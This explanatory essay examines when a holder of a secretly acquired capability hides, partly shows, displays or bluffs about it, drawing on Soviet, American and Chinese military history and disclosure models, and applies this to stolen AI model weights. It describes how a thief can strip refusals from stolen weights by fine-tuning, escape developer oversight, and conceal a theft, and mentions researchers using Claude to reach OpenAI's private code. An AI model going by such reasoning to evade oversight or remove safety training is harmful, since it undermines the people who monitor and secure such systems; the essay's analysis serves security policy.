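# Hiding, showing or overstating a secretly acquired capability, from the Soviet bomb to stolen AI weights

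## What a holder of a secret capability has to decide

A state or company that secretly acquires a capability, whether a weapon, an aircraft or a piece of software, has to decide how much of it to show rivals. The Soviet Union made opposite choices about two copies of American designs in the late 1940s. It flew its copied bomber over Moscow at a public air show in August 1947, but when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, it announced nothing, and the US government made the test public.

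An artificial intelligence (AI) developer that had stolen a rival's model could now face the same decision. Nobody has publicly documented such a theft from a leading developer, so most claims about the AI case are inferences, and most of the evidence comes from the older cases. Below, the *holder* is the state, group or company that has the secretly acquired capability, and an *observer* is any rival trying to estimate what the holder has. If the holder stole the capability, the victim is one of the observers, and usually the one best able to recognise it.

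### The four options

*Concealment* means acting so that observers do not learn that the capability exists. Rivals then keep planning as if the holder lacked it. They don't build new defences or speed up their own programmes, and they have nothing to punish. For some capabilities, this is nearly all of their value. A way into a rival's computer network, for example, works until the rival learns enough to close it. This makes it a *clandestine capability*, one that loses value once rivals know enough to counter it. However, a hidden capability can't deter rivals, impress allies or attract customers. The holder also has to ration its use, since any visible use might reveal it.

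*Partial disclosure* means showing that a capability exists while hiding how good it is, how it works or how much of it there is. For example, a government might admit to having a missile but hide its range and numbers. This gives the government some deterrence and leaves rivals unsure what to defend against. The rivals will guess, and the government has only limited control over whether they guess too high or too low.

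AI developers routinely hold back stronger models for innocent reasons. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the American developer Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, then its top model, and that it did not plan to release it. Because honest developers keep better models in-house, an observer can't infer much from the fact that a developer is holding something back. A dishonest developer could exploit this with a *degraded release*, publishing a model deliberately weaker than the best it holds.

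*Display* means showing the capability at its true strength. It makes the holder's claim believable, because an aircraft in flight or a model that anyone can question is much better evidence than a press statement. A holder that wants to deter an enemy or win customers will often need such evidence. But display also lets observers study the capability for weaknesses.

A holder *bluffs* when it claims or stages more capability than it has. A successful bluff brings deterrence or prestige without the expense of building everything claimed. Bluffing is easier when the holder has some real capability, because observers who have seen one working example may struggle to tell whether ten more exist or a hundred. A successful bluff can be as dangerous as an exposed one, because rivals respond to the strength they believe in, perhaps by arming against it, and the holder then has to meet that response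 with what it actually has.

In practice, holders combine hiding, showing and overstating. A state can display an aircraft, conceal its range and bluff about how many it has built. It can also tell allies what it hides from enemies. It can change its mind, but mostly from hiding to showing, because observers will not forget a capability they have seen. The choice is also not entirely the holder's. Moscow kept its first atomic test secret in 1949, but the United States detected it and announced it publicly.

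### The thief's two secrets

An inventor working in private has one secret, that the capability exists, and can reveal it whenever that is useful. A thief also has a *secret of origin*, the fact that it stole or copied the capability, so it must first consider whether showing the capability will expose the theft.

Showing a stolen capability can point to the theft if it resembles the original. The victim knows its own design in detail, including arbitrary choices and mistakes that an independent inventor would have no reason to repeat. Timing can also point to theft, even for observers who don't know the original. They usually have a rough idea of how fast the holder has been progressing, so they can notice a *capability jump*, a gain larger than that past rate would lead them to expect. Theft could explain the jump, but so could a real breakthrough or a misjudgment of the earlier rate. A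 jump alone is therefore grounds for suspicion and not much more.

A victim can also learn about the theft first, by catching a spy or finding traces of an intruder in its network. It then infers the capability from the theft, possibly without ever seeing it in use. The victim may well overestimate the capability, because it knows what the thief took but not what the thief has managed to do with it.

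How important it is to hide the way a capability was acquired depends on what would happen if others found out. A company might face prosecution, sanctions and the loss of customers, while a state already hostile to its victim may have little left to lose. The Soviet leadership evidently worried little about this in 1947, when it publicly flew a copy of an American bomber that anyone familiar with the original could recognize.

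The holder also benefits if the victim doesn't know about the theft. Copying a blueprint or a file, unlike stealing a machine, leaves the original in place, so the victim may never find out. It then has no reason to look for signs that someone else has the capability. It will estimate the holder's strength from what it can observe, such as staff, factories, published work and past pace. It may get all of these right and still reach the wrong estimate, because they don't reflect what was stolen. Collecting more information of the same kind would not fix the error. A victim that knows about the theft can work out what the thief would need in order to use the stolen item, and look for that. It can also limit the damage by changing what it can and speeding up work on a replacement.

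So a holder gains from a period in which the victim suspects nothing, even if the holder plans to reveal the capability eventually. Partial disclosure is also safer during that period, because an unsuspecting victim is more likely to believe that a modest public showing is all the holder has.

A similar problem has come up in American arguments about China. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". He was warning against complacency and did not allege theft. Others in the article argued that good benchmark scores do not show that China has solved its shortage of computing power and infrastructure. That is a reasonable argument about what Chinese developers could build themselves, but it would be weaker if one of them had stolen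 a finished model. How much weaker depends on what else a thief gets with the model.

### What stolen weights give a thief

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. A 2024 study of how to secure weights, by the American research institute RAND, likened them to a developer's crown jewels. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to move. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced models, notes that trained weights are in effect a single computer file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and copying them would leave the original working.

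A thief who has the model's weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of using the full model this way at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Because the thief runs the model on their own machines, they also escape the developer's supervision. Ordinary customers' requests pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can log them, refuse them or close the customer's account.

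The thief can also adapt the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that an attacker with the weights can cheaply unlock every capability the model has, and that a leak would be disastrous unless someone invented safety training that fine-tuning could not undo. No one can recall the stolen copy. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting weights before sufficiently capable systems exist, partly because a government's ability to respond may be much weaker after a theft.

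*Certified Safe* calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense of hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about right for the stolen model but much less true of its successors. RAND describes weights as the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and the thief gets only the result. Stealing the file doesn't provide chips, training data in a form the thief could simply reuse, or the engineers who know which of many attempted methods worked. A thief with nothing else has the victim's ability as of the day of the theft, while the victim keeps developing better models.

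This could matter less if AI systems come to speed up AI research itself, a possibility on which Wasil and colleagues base their scenarios. To the extent that they do, a stolen model would supply some of the skill needed to train its successor, though the thief would still need the chips.

Chips also limit what the thief can do in the meantime, because the number it has determines how many copies of the model it can run at once, and how fast. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the hardware and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that was not previously on the market and that offers an unbeatable mix of price and performance, but selling that model openly would expose it to the company most likely to recognise it. Private use,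 in espionage or weapons research for instance, needs far fewer copies than a public service does, so a thief short of chips has a commercial reason for concealment as well as the strategic ones.

### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later, but the year brought plenty of evidence that people are trying to get inside the leading developers and that a capable state might succeed.

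The nearest thing to a public break-in was a test by researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, who used Anthropic's Claude model to get into OpenAI's systems. They reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code is not the same as weights, and the researchers were not thieves, but the episode makes it harder to assume that outsiders can't get in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies have accused six Chinese firms of large-scale *distillation*, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability without access to its weights.

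Developers also worry about insiders. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic says that applicants using false identities have targeted it and that it expects more. Anthropic also warns in the filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. It has hired from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees, and OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices. The article opens with a stalking case involving staff of the software company Palantir, a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and an affair at the chipmaker Nvidia, none of which was a theft of weights.

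The most direct evidence on whether a state could steal AI weights comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies stand at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 should keep out criminals, but only levels 4 and 5 aim to stop government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about method, but it does less to rebut the conclusion, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no other leading developer does better.

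The gap persists partly because closing it would hurt the companies. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could slow the development of new models.

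All these accounts treat the theft of weights as a risk, and none reports that it has happened. That is some evidence that it hasn't, but it is weaker than it looks, because the public record would be the same if a thief had concealed the theft or the victim had discovered it and kept quiet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, followed by trusted channels for sharing incident reports between developers and government. Without such channels, one company's discovery may never reach the others.

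Silence may be only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially sees a one in five chance that some state has taken a leading developer's weights, and thinks such a theft would stay out of public view four times in five. The probability of a theft followed by silence is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and the probability of no theft is 0.8. Given silence, the chance of a theft is 0.16 out of 0.96, or one in six, barely below the observer's initial estimate. If thefts came to light four times in five instead, silence would lower the chance to about one in twenty. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how reliably developers would notice a state inside their systems and how readily they would disclose it. Anthropic's "out of scope" describes its safeguards in general rather than its ability to detect a theft, but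 it hardly supports the assumption that most thefts would come to light.

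## Theories of when to hide, show or bluff

A government with a secret weapon usually can't make its enemy fear the weapon and also keep the enemy unprepared for it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) built a theory of military secrecy on this trade-off. Revealing a clandestine capability brings political influence but reduces the capability's military value, because the rival can start work on a countermeasure. Most weapons, such as tanks, lose much less of their value when the enemy learns about them.

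Telling an enemy about a capability without demonstrating it is a poor compromise. Green and Long (2017) pointed out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that an enemy will probably disbelieve an unsupported claim that someone can switch off its missiles. But a convincing demonstration may also show the enemy what to fix.

### When influence is worth the loss of surprise

Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to show clandestine capabilities. Green and Long argue that this is less true in a long peacetime rivalry, when a government has years to benefit from looking strong. They expect a government to reveal a clandestine capability if it can replace that capability and doubts that the rival can counter it. A government with a substitute loses less when the rival responds, and a slow or badly organised rival may hardly respond at all.

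Their clearest case for hiding is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command, including the command of nuclear forces. The United States had nothing else like it, the Soviets could have defeated it fairly easily, and Washington gave them no hint of it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington instead released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release showed the Soviets what the Americans could hear, but the source was not unique. Changing codes and procedures would also have been expensive, and the Soviet air-defence forces would probably have resisted a major overhaul.

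Both decisions fit the theory, though neither is a strong test of it. The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence, and Green and Long infer Washington's reasoning about the airliner from the circumstances.

*Conceal or Reveal?* relies mainly on a longer case, the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking these submarines, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to regain part of their lost advantage. By the 1980s American policy looked different. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe aggressive exercises in seas near the Soviet Union and a strategy that explicitly targeted the missile submarines, partly to put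 pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis, which could work only if the Soviet government knew its submarines were in danger.

The Soviets pulled their submarines back into waters near home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, attributes this partly to improving Western methods of hunting submarines. But Soviet missiles had also gained range, so the submarines no longer needed to approach the American coast. The retreat is therefore weak evidence of what American signals achieved.

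Secrecy can also weaken the capability it is meant to protect. Holmes argues that forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly, and objects that Green and Long say too little about this. In the 1860s the French army developed the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun, in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use the gun. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study of how states time their revelations, gives this as a reason it made so little difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

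### Showing part of it: American stealth aircraft

A holder can sometimes avoid the trade-off for a while by showing what a capability does and hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth, the techniques that make an aircraft hard for radar to detect. Mahnken gives a fuller history.

The Soviets could have read about stealth almost from the start. An American trade magazine reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for designs of an aircraft that could escape radar. In August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The Pentagon still hid the first product, the F-117 attack aircraft, which flew in 1981 and became operational in October 1983. The F-117 was kept out of a 1986 raid on Libya because the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger,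 didn't want to reveal it. The Pentagon unveiled it only in November 1988. Observers therefore knew from 1980 that stealth was coming, but had no official word until then that a squadron was already flying. They had to guess at the details, and a toy company's 1986 model of the "F-19 Stealth Fighter" looked little like the real aircraft.

American intelligence officers apparently tried to influence Soviet guesses about stealth. French intelligence had obtained a dossier on what Soviet spies were looking for in the West, and one of the architects of the resulting deception later wrote that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth. By 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat, but had no evidence that they had a system to counter it. Even so, according to Mahnken, Soviet air-defence budgets rose by 8% a year after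 the F-117 entered service. American planners welcomed this because money spent on defending Soviet airspace could not pay for offensive weapons.

Several of these disclosures had domestic motives, and a rival who treated each one as a message to Moscow would have misread them. Brown made his announcement partly to deflect criticism of the cancellation of the B-1 bomber, and partly because stealth would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused its predecessor of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. The larger B-2 bomber followed twelve days later. The Air Force had ranked security above performance, schedule and cost in the B-2 programme, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to the bill. But in 1986 it published the overall cost because members of Congress suspected it of using secrecy to avoid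 scrutiny.

Rivals can also copy what they see. Allison and Herzog raised this objection to Green and Long's theory in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), which includes a reply from Green and Long. The theory partly accounts for the risk, because a rival that can copy quickly can also respond quickly. It accounts less well for third parties. Other governments may learn from a signal meant for Moscow that a technology is worth pursuing, and the holder then faces more armed rivals even if it can replace what it revealed.

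Mahnken's cases suggest that the danger varies widely. The Americans developed the B-1 in the open, and it influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160 bomber. Stealth was much harder to imitate. Knowing that something is possible may remove some of a rival's doubt, but the rival still has to work out the engineering. In 1984, nine years after the first press report, the CIA thought that any Soviet stealth programme was probably in its very early stages and would not produce a deployed aircraft until the 1990s.

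Mahnken offers his own criteria for deciding what to reveal. Two closely match Green and Long's conditions: how fast the rival could counter the capability, and how soon the holder could produce something new. He also asks how much the rival fears the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, and how much a countermeasure would cost. An expensive countermeasure can be a reason to reveal the capability even when the rival is sure to build it. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Mahnken doubts that this would work as well against China, whose economy is much stronger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was.

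### Why silence need not give a holder away

Observers can also draw conclusions from what a holder doesn't show. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence might give a holder no protection. In their models, a holder can prove its strength without losing anything, and everyone knows that it can. It can also stay silent, but it can't lie.

Suppose strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each holder wants observers to think it as strong as possible. If only holders above 0.9 show their proof, observers will estimate the silent ones at 0.45 on average. Every holder above 0.45 then has a reason to show its proof too. That lowers the average of those still silent to about 0.23, so everyone above 0.23 shows proof as well, and so on down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets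 Lecture 8*, explains it with students deciding whether to mention their grades. Once the best students do, each next-best group has a reason to follow, until an employer can assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet.

The argument fails if some holders have nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm their business. In its model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so observers can't tell them from managers withholding bad news. The same holds for weapons if some programmes have not yet produced a convincing test or prototype.

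Let *p* be the chance that a holder has proof it could show, whatever its strength. A holder with proof will show it if its strength is above some threshold *t*, and otherwise keep quiet. The silent group then contains two kinds of holder:

- those without proof, who make up 1 − *p* of all holders and have an average strength of 1/2;
- those with proof of a strength below *t*, who make up *pt* of all holders and have an average strength of *t*/2.

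A holder exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If it shows its proof, observers put it at *t*. If it keeps quiet, they put it at the average of the silent group, so that average must also equal *t*:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*] = *t*

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

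| Chance of having proof (*p*) | Threshold, and observers' estimate of a silent holder (*t*) | Share of all holders who are silent | Share of silent holders who are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |

When few holders have proof, observers learn almost nothing from silence and estimate a silent holder's strength at close to the overall average of 0.5. When nine in ten have proof, most silent holders are hiding it, but observers still can't assume that a silent holder is as weak as possible. Their estimates are right on average but can be badly wrong about any one holder. With *p* at 0.5, they give the same estimate of 0.41 to a holder of strength 0.1 that is hiding its proof and a holder of strength 0.9 that has no proof yet.

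Real holders may not behave as these models predict. Smith notes that companies often volunteer bad news, more often than the models can explain, perhaps because managers want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. He also thinks that when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it explains their silence better than a possible lack of proof does. Leaks complicate the choice further. Guttman and Kremer (2024) modelled a company whose investors also receive outside news, which may be real or fake. They found two thresholds instead of one. Managers always disclose above the upper threshold, never below the lower one, and sometimes in between.

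### Strong holders that prefer to look weak

The holder in all these models wants to look strong, but one that expects a fight may not. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, starts from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China threatened to intervene to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea, but it took almost none of the visible steps that would have made the threat believable. In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had actually moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding them from aircraft by day. The Americans attacked, and the Chinese defeated the offensive.

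If China wanted to deter the Americans, hiding its army defeated that purpose. Slantchev argues that showing the army would have helped only if the Americans then stopped. If they had kept advancing, they would have been better prepared, and their aircraft might have destroyed the Chinese forces before they could fight. Some scholars think that the Chinese threats were credible and that Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted the war.

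In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, which the other can accept or refuse. Refusing means war, and the side that refuses must first decide whether to spend resources on extra preparation, which is worthwhile against a strong enemy but not against a weak one. If the side making the demand is strong, it can demand a lot, which reveals its strength, or copy the modest demand of a weak side. The modest demand gets it less if the other side accepts, but if the other side refuses, it fights an unprepared opponent.

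An example with invented numbers shows how often a strong side can feign weakness. Suppose the opponent must use resources worth 0.25 to prepare, where everything in dispute is worth 1. Preparing lowers a strong side's chance of winning by 0.4 and a weak side's by 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent thinks the other side is more likely strong than weak. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 sides the opponent might face are strong. If 40 of those 60 make the same modest demand as the 40 weak ones, an opponent who hears it faces even odds that the side is strong and doesn't prepare. A strong side can therefore feign weakness two times in three. If 90 in 100 were strong, only 10 of the 90 could hide among the 10 weak ones, so strong sides can feign weakness less often when weak ones are rarer.

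Surprisingly, Slantchev finds that a strong side feigns weakness less often when being unprepared would hurt the opponent more, even though the strong side would then gain more from the deception. The opponent knows what it stands to lose, so it prepares on a smaller suspicion. If preparation lowered a strong enemy's chances by 0.6 instead of 0.4, the opponent would prepare whenever it thought the enemy was more than 30% likely to be strong, and only about 17 of the 60 could hide.

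When preparation is costly enough, the model also leads to much the same conclusion as Green and Long's advice to reveal a capability when the rival is unlikely to respond. If preparation cost more than 0.4 in the original example, the opponent would not prepare even against an enemy it knew to be strong, so a strong side would have no reason to hide.

A holder can have reasons to look weak in peacetime too. Mahnken describes how China's armed forces long concealed new weapons under a policy of "hide and bide", so that other countries would not band together against them. China later began to show more of its weapons, and in 2015 it paraded missiles designed to hit ships and to reach the American base on Guam. If some strong holders prefer to look weak, as they may in Slantchev's model, observers can't assume that a holder with something impressive would have shown it. Silence then has more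 possible explanations than in Dye's model, where holders stay silent because they are weak or have no proof.

### What a bluff is worth

Some bluffs need little equipment. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers past in a way meant to make the fleet look much larger. Other bluffs involve staging a technical success. The best-documented American attempt is the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, in which the US Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by colliding with it. The first three tests failed. After the fourth, the Army reported that the interceptor had found and destroyed its target.

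In 1993 the *New York Times* alleged that the test was rigged to fool Moscow and had fooled Congress too. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, confirmed only part of this. The Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet estimates of American missile defences. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results. According to Mahnken, the testers would have blown up the target if the interceptor had come close, but it missed by too much. He writes as if the plan also covered the third test, but GAO found that the department had dropped it by then. GAO also concluded that the interceptor really did hit the target in the fourth test, guided by its own heat sensor. The testers had made the target easier for that sensor to detect. GAO thought this reasonable, given doubts about the sensor, but the department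 did not tell Congress about the enhancement or the deception plan.

Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that they "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". The deception can't explain their reaction, because it never produced a false hit. America's general reputation for technology probably did more to convince them, and a failed bluff would have put that reputation at risk. According to Mahnken, one reason for dropping the plan was a fear that discovery would make the Soviets doubt American technical superiority, which was real.

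The value of a bluff depends heavily on the risk of exposure, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bluff brings a gain *g* each year, rivals have a chance *h* of exposing it in any year, and exposure ends the gains and causes a loss *L*. The bluff lasts 1/*h* years on average, so its expected value is *g*/*h* − *L*. Let *g* be 2 and *L* be 10. If *h* is 0.1, the bluff lasts ten years on average and its expected value is 20 − 10 = 10. If *h* is 0.25, it lasts four years on average and its expected value is 8 − 10 = −2. The holder breaks even when *h* equals *g*/*L*, which is 0.2 here.

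On these assumptions, making a bad bluff true, for example by building the missing weapons within three years, isn't enough to make it worthwhile. The deadline reduces the expected gains and the expected loss in the same proportion, so at *h* = 0.25 the value improves from −2 to about −1.2 but stays negative. The holder would need some benefit that outlasts the bluff, such as a treaty signed while rivals still believed it.

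The chance of exposure can also change after the bluff has begun, as it did for Nikita Khrushchev's missile claims once American satellites could look for the missiles. By then, admitting the truth brings on the loss the holder wanted to avoid. The yearly gain also depends on how rivals respond, though the calculation treats it as fixed. The gain is larger if they waste money on useless defences, as the Soviets did with the MiG-25, but it may disappear if they build weapons that threaten the holder.

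### What theft adds

A thief has a further reason to keep quiet, because showing the capability may reveal where it came from. Theft also tends to weaken both of Green and Long's reasons for revealing. The victim already knows the design and its flaws, so it can probably devise a countermeasure faster than other rivals could. The thief may also be unable to replace what it reveals, since an alerted victim can close off the thief's way in.

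The disclosure models can treat the risk of revealing a capability's origin as a cost of showing proof. Smith describes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which every holder has proof but showing it costs an amount *c*. With strength again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a holder at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2, the average strength of everyone below it, by staying silent. The two are equal when *t* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 therefore silences holders with strength up to 0.2, a cost of 0.3 those up to 0.6, and a cost of 0.5 or more everyone.

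Observers in that model know about the cost and allow for it, but a victim that suspects nothing does not. Suppose the victim reasons as in Dye's model, with half of all holders having proof, and so puts the strength of any silent holder at 0.41. An honest holder that can prove a strength of 0.7 would show it. A thief of the same strength would lose 0.3 from exposure of the theft, which would leave it with 0.4. That is less than the 0.41 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent, and the victim underestimates its strength by almost 0.3. The thief doesn't have to act weak, as a strong side does in Slantchev's model, because its rivals already judge it by its past progress.

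Showing a stronger capability is probably also riskier for a thief, since a larger jump in capability attracts more suspicion. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which better news makes an outsider more likely to do something that harms the company. In some of its equilibria, companies disclose only moderate values and hide the worst and the best. A thief in that position would show a moderate capability and hide an outstanding one.

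A thief that shows a stolen capability and claims to have invented it is bluffing about the capability's origin but not its strength. The earlier formula still applies if *g* is the yearly benefit of the display, *h* is the yearly chance that someone traces the theft, and *L* is the penalty if they do. With a penalty of 10 and a one in four chance of being traced each year, showing a genuine capability has an expected value of −2. For a government that would lose only 2 if the theft were traced, the same display has an expected value of +6.

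## The Soviet Union's copied bomber and copied atomic bomb, 1944 to 1951

A government has little more to lose by displaying what it stole if the victim already knows about the theft. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position with the American B-29 bomber, since Washington knew that several B-29s had come down on Soviet territory and never returned. The Americans knew less about what Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, their wartime atomic bomb programme. They knew of some leaks but not how much had got out. Moscow showed off its copy of the bomber but hid its copy of the bomb, even though Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, enforced the deadlines on both projects.

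### The bomber over Moscow

The B-29 had pressurised cabins and guns that the crew aimed remotely using analogue computers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than that of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 of the aircraft under Lend-Lease, the American scheme for supplying wartime allies, and got none. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Three more soon followed, one of which crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and later let them leave quietly through Iran, but it kept the aircraft.

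In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept a second as a reference and used a third for test flights. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on a 12-year investigation by the Smithsonian Institution. Some 900 factories and institutes took part. Stalin wanted no deviations, because a change to one part would force changes to others. But Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American dimensions, so the engineers had to work out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They also fitted Soviet engines and larger guns. The finished Tu-4 still came within 1% of its planned weight.

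Three Tu-4s flew over the Tushino air show in Moscow on 3 August 1947. Western observers could not tell them from B-29s. This was reassuring at first, because the Soviets had three missing B-29s in flying condition. The aircraft at the show could have been those three, in which case the flypast was no evidence of what Soviet industry could build.

Accounts differ on what ruled this out. In a popular version, a fourth bomber then appeared, one more than the number of American B-29s the Soviets could have kept flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the three bombers were instead joined by a Tu-70, a passenger version of the B-29. The Americans had lost no such airliner, so Soviet factories must have built it. A fourth bomber would have been stronger evidence, because it would have proved that at least one of the bombers was a copy. The Tu-70 proved only that the Soviets could build something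 very close to a B-29, so observers had to infer that they had also built the bombers.

Moscow gave up little by showing the Tu-4. A bomber keeps most of its value when the enemy knows about it, and the Soviets could hardly have hidden the hundreds they were about to build. More than 270 were in service by 1950. Von Hardesty, a curator involved in the Smithsonian's research, credits the Tu-4 and the jets that succeeded it with prompting the United States to build up its air defences, including Nike anti-aircraft missiles. The display may have contributed to this spending, which could count as either a harm or a benefit to Moscow.

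### What Beria hid from his own physicists

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that the Americans were hiding something before he had any access to spy reports. During the war he published an article on nuclear physics in an American journal, and nobody responded. The recent discovery of fission had made the field one of the most exciting in science, so he concluded that the Americans had gone quiet because they were working on a weapon. He eventually wrote to Stalin about it. The journal's editors had printed the article because they feared that rejecting it would give the secret away. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) discusses this episode as part of a symposium on a book by the historian Michael Gordin.

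In October 1941 spies gave Moscow much better evidence, a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Beria suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, then turned it into a crash programme after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them searching for or mining uranium.

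The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The simplest kind of atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, like a shell down a gun barrel. Plutonium is easier to obtain in quantity than bomb-grade uranium, but it starts reacting too early for this method to work. The designer has to surround it with explosives that crush it inwards, a method called *implosion*. Fuchs and Hall told the Soviets that plutonium needed implosion before Soviet scientists had any plutonium to experiment on.

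Historians disagree about how much else the spies contributed. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin said the Soviets got about 1,000 pages of relevant material, much of it incomplete or out of date. In his account, they received only the basic idea of implosion and had to work out the rest. They learned what kinds of plant to build mainly from the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in August 1945.

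Holloway thinks Fuchs also supplied a rather detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told him that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* also describes Khariton's 1946 specification as structurally similar to the American weapon. This evidence favours Holloway on the design, but Gordin's point about the plants may still be right, since building them took far more people and time than designing the bomb.

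Most of the Soviet physicists did not know they were working from stolen information. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of it. The heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read some papers after signing a promise not to share the contents. Even Khariton saw only selected pages, according to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу*.

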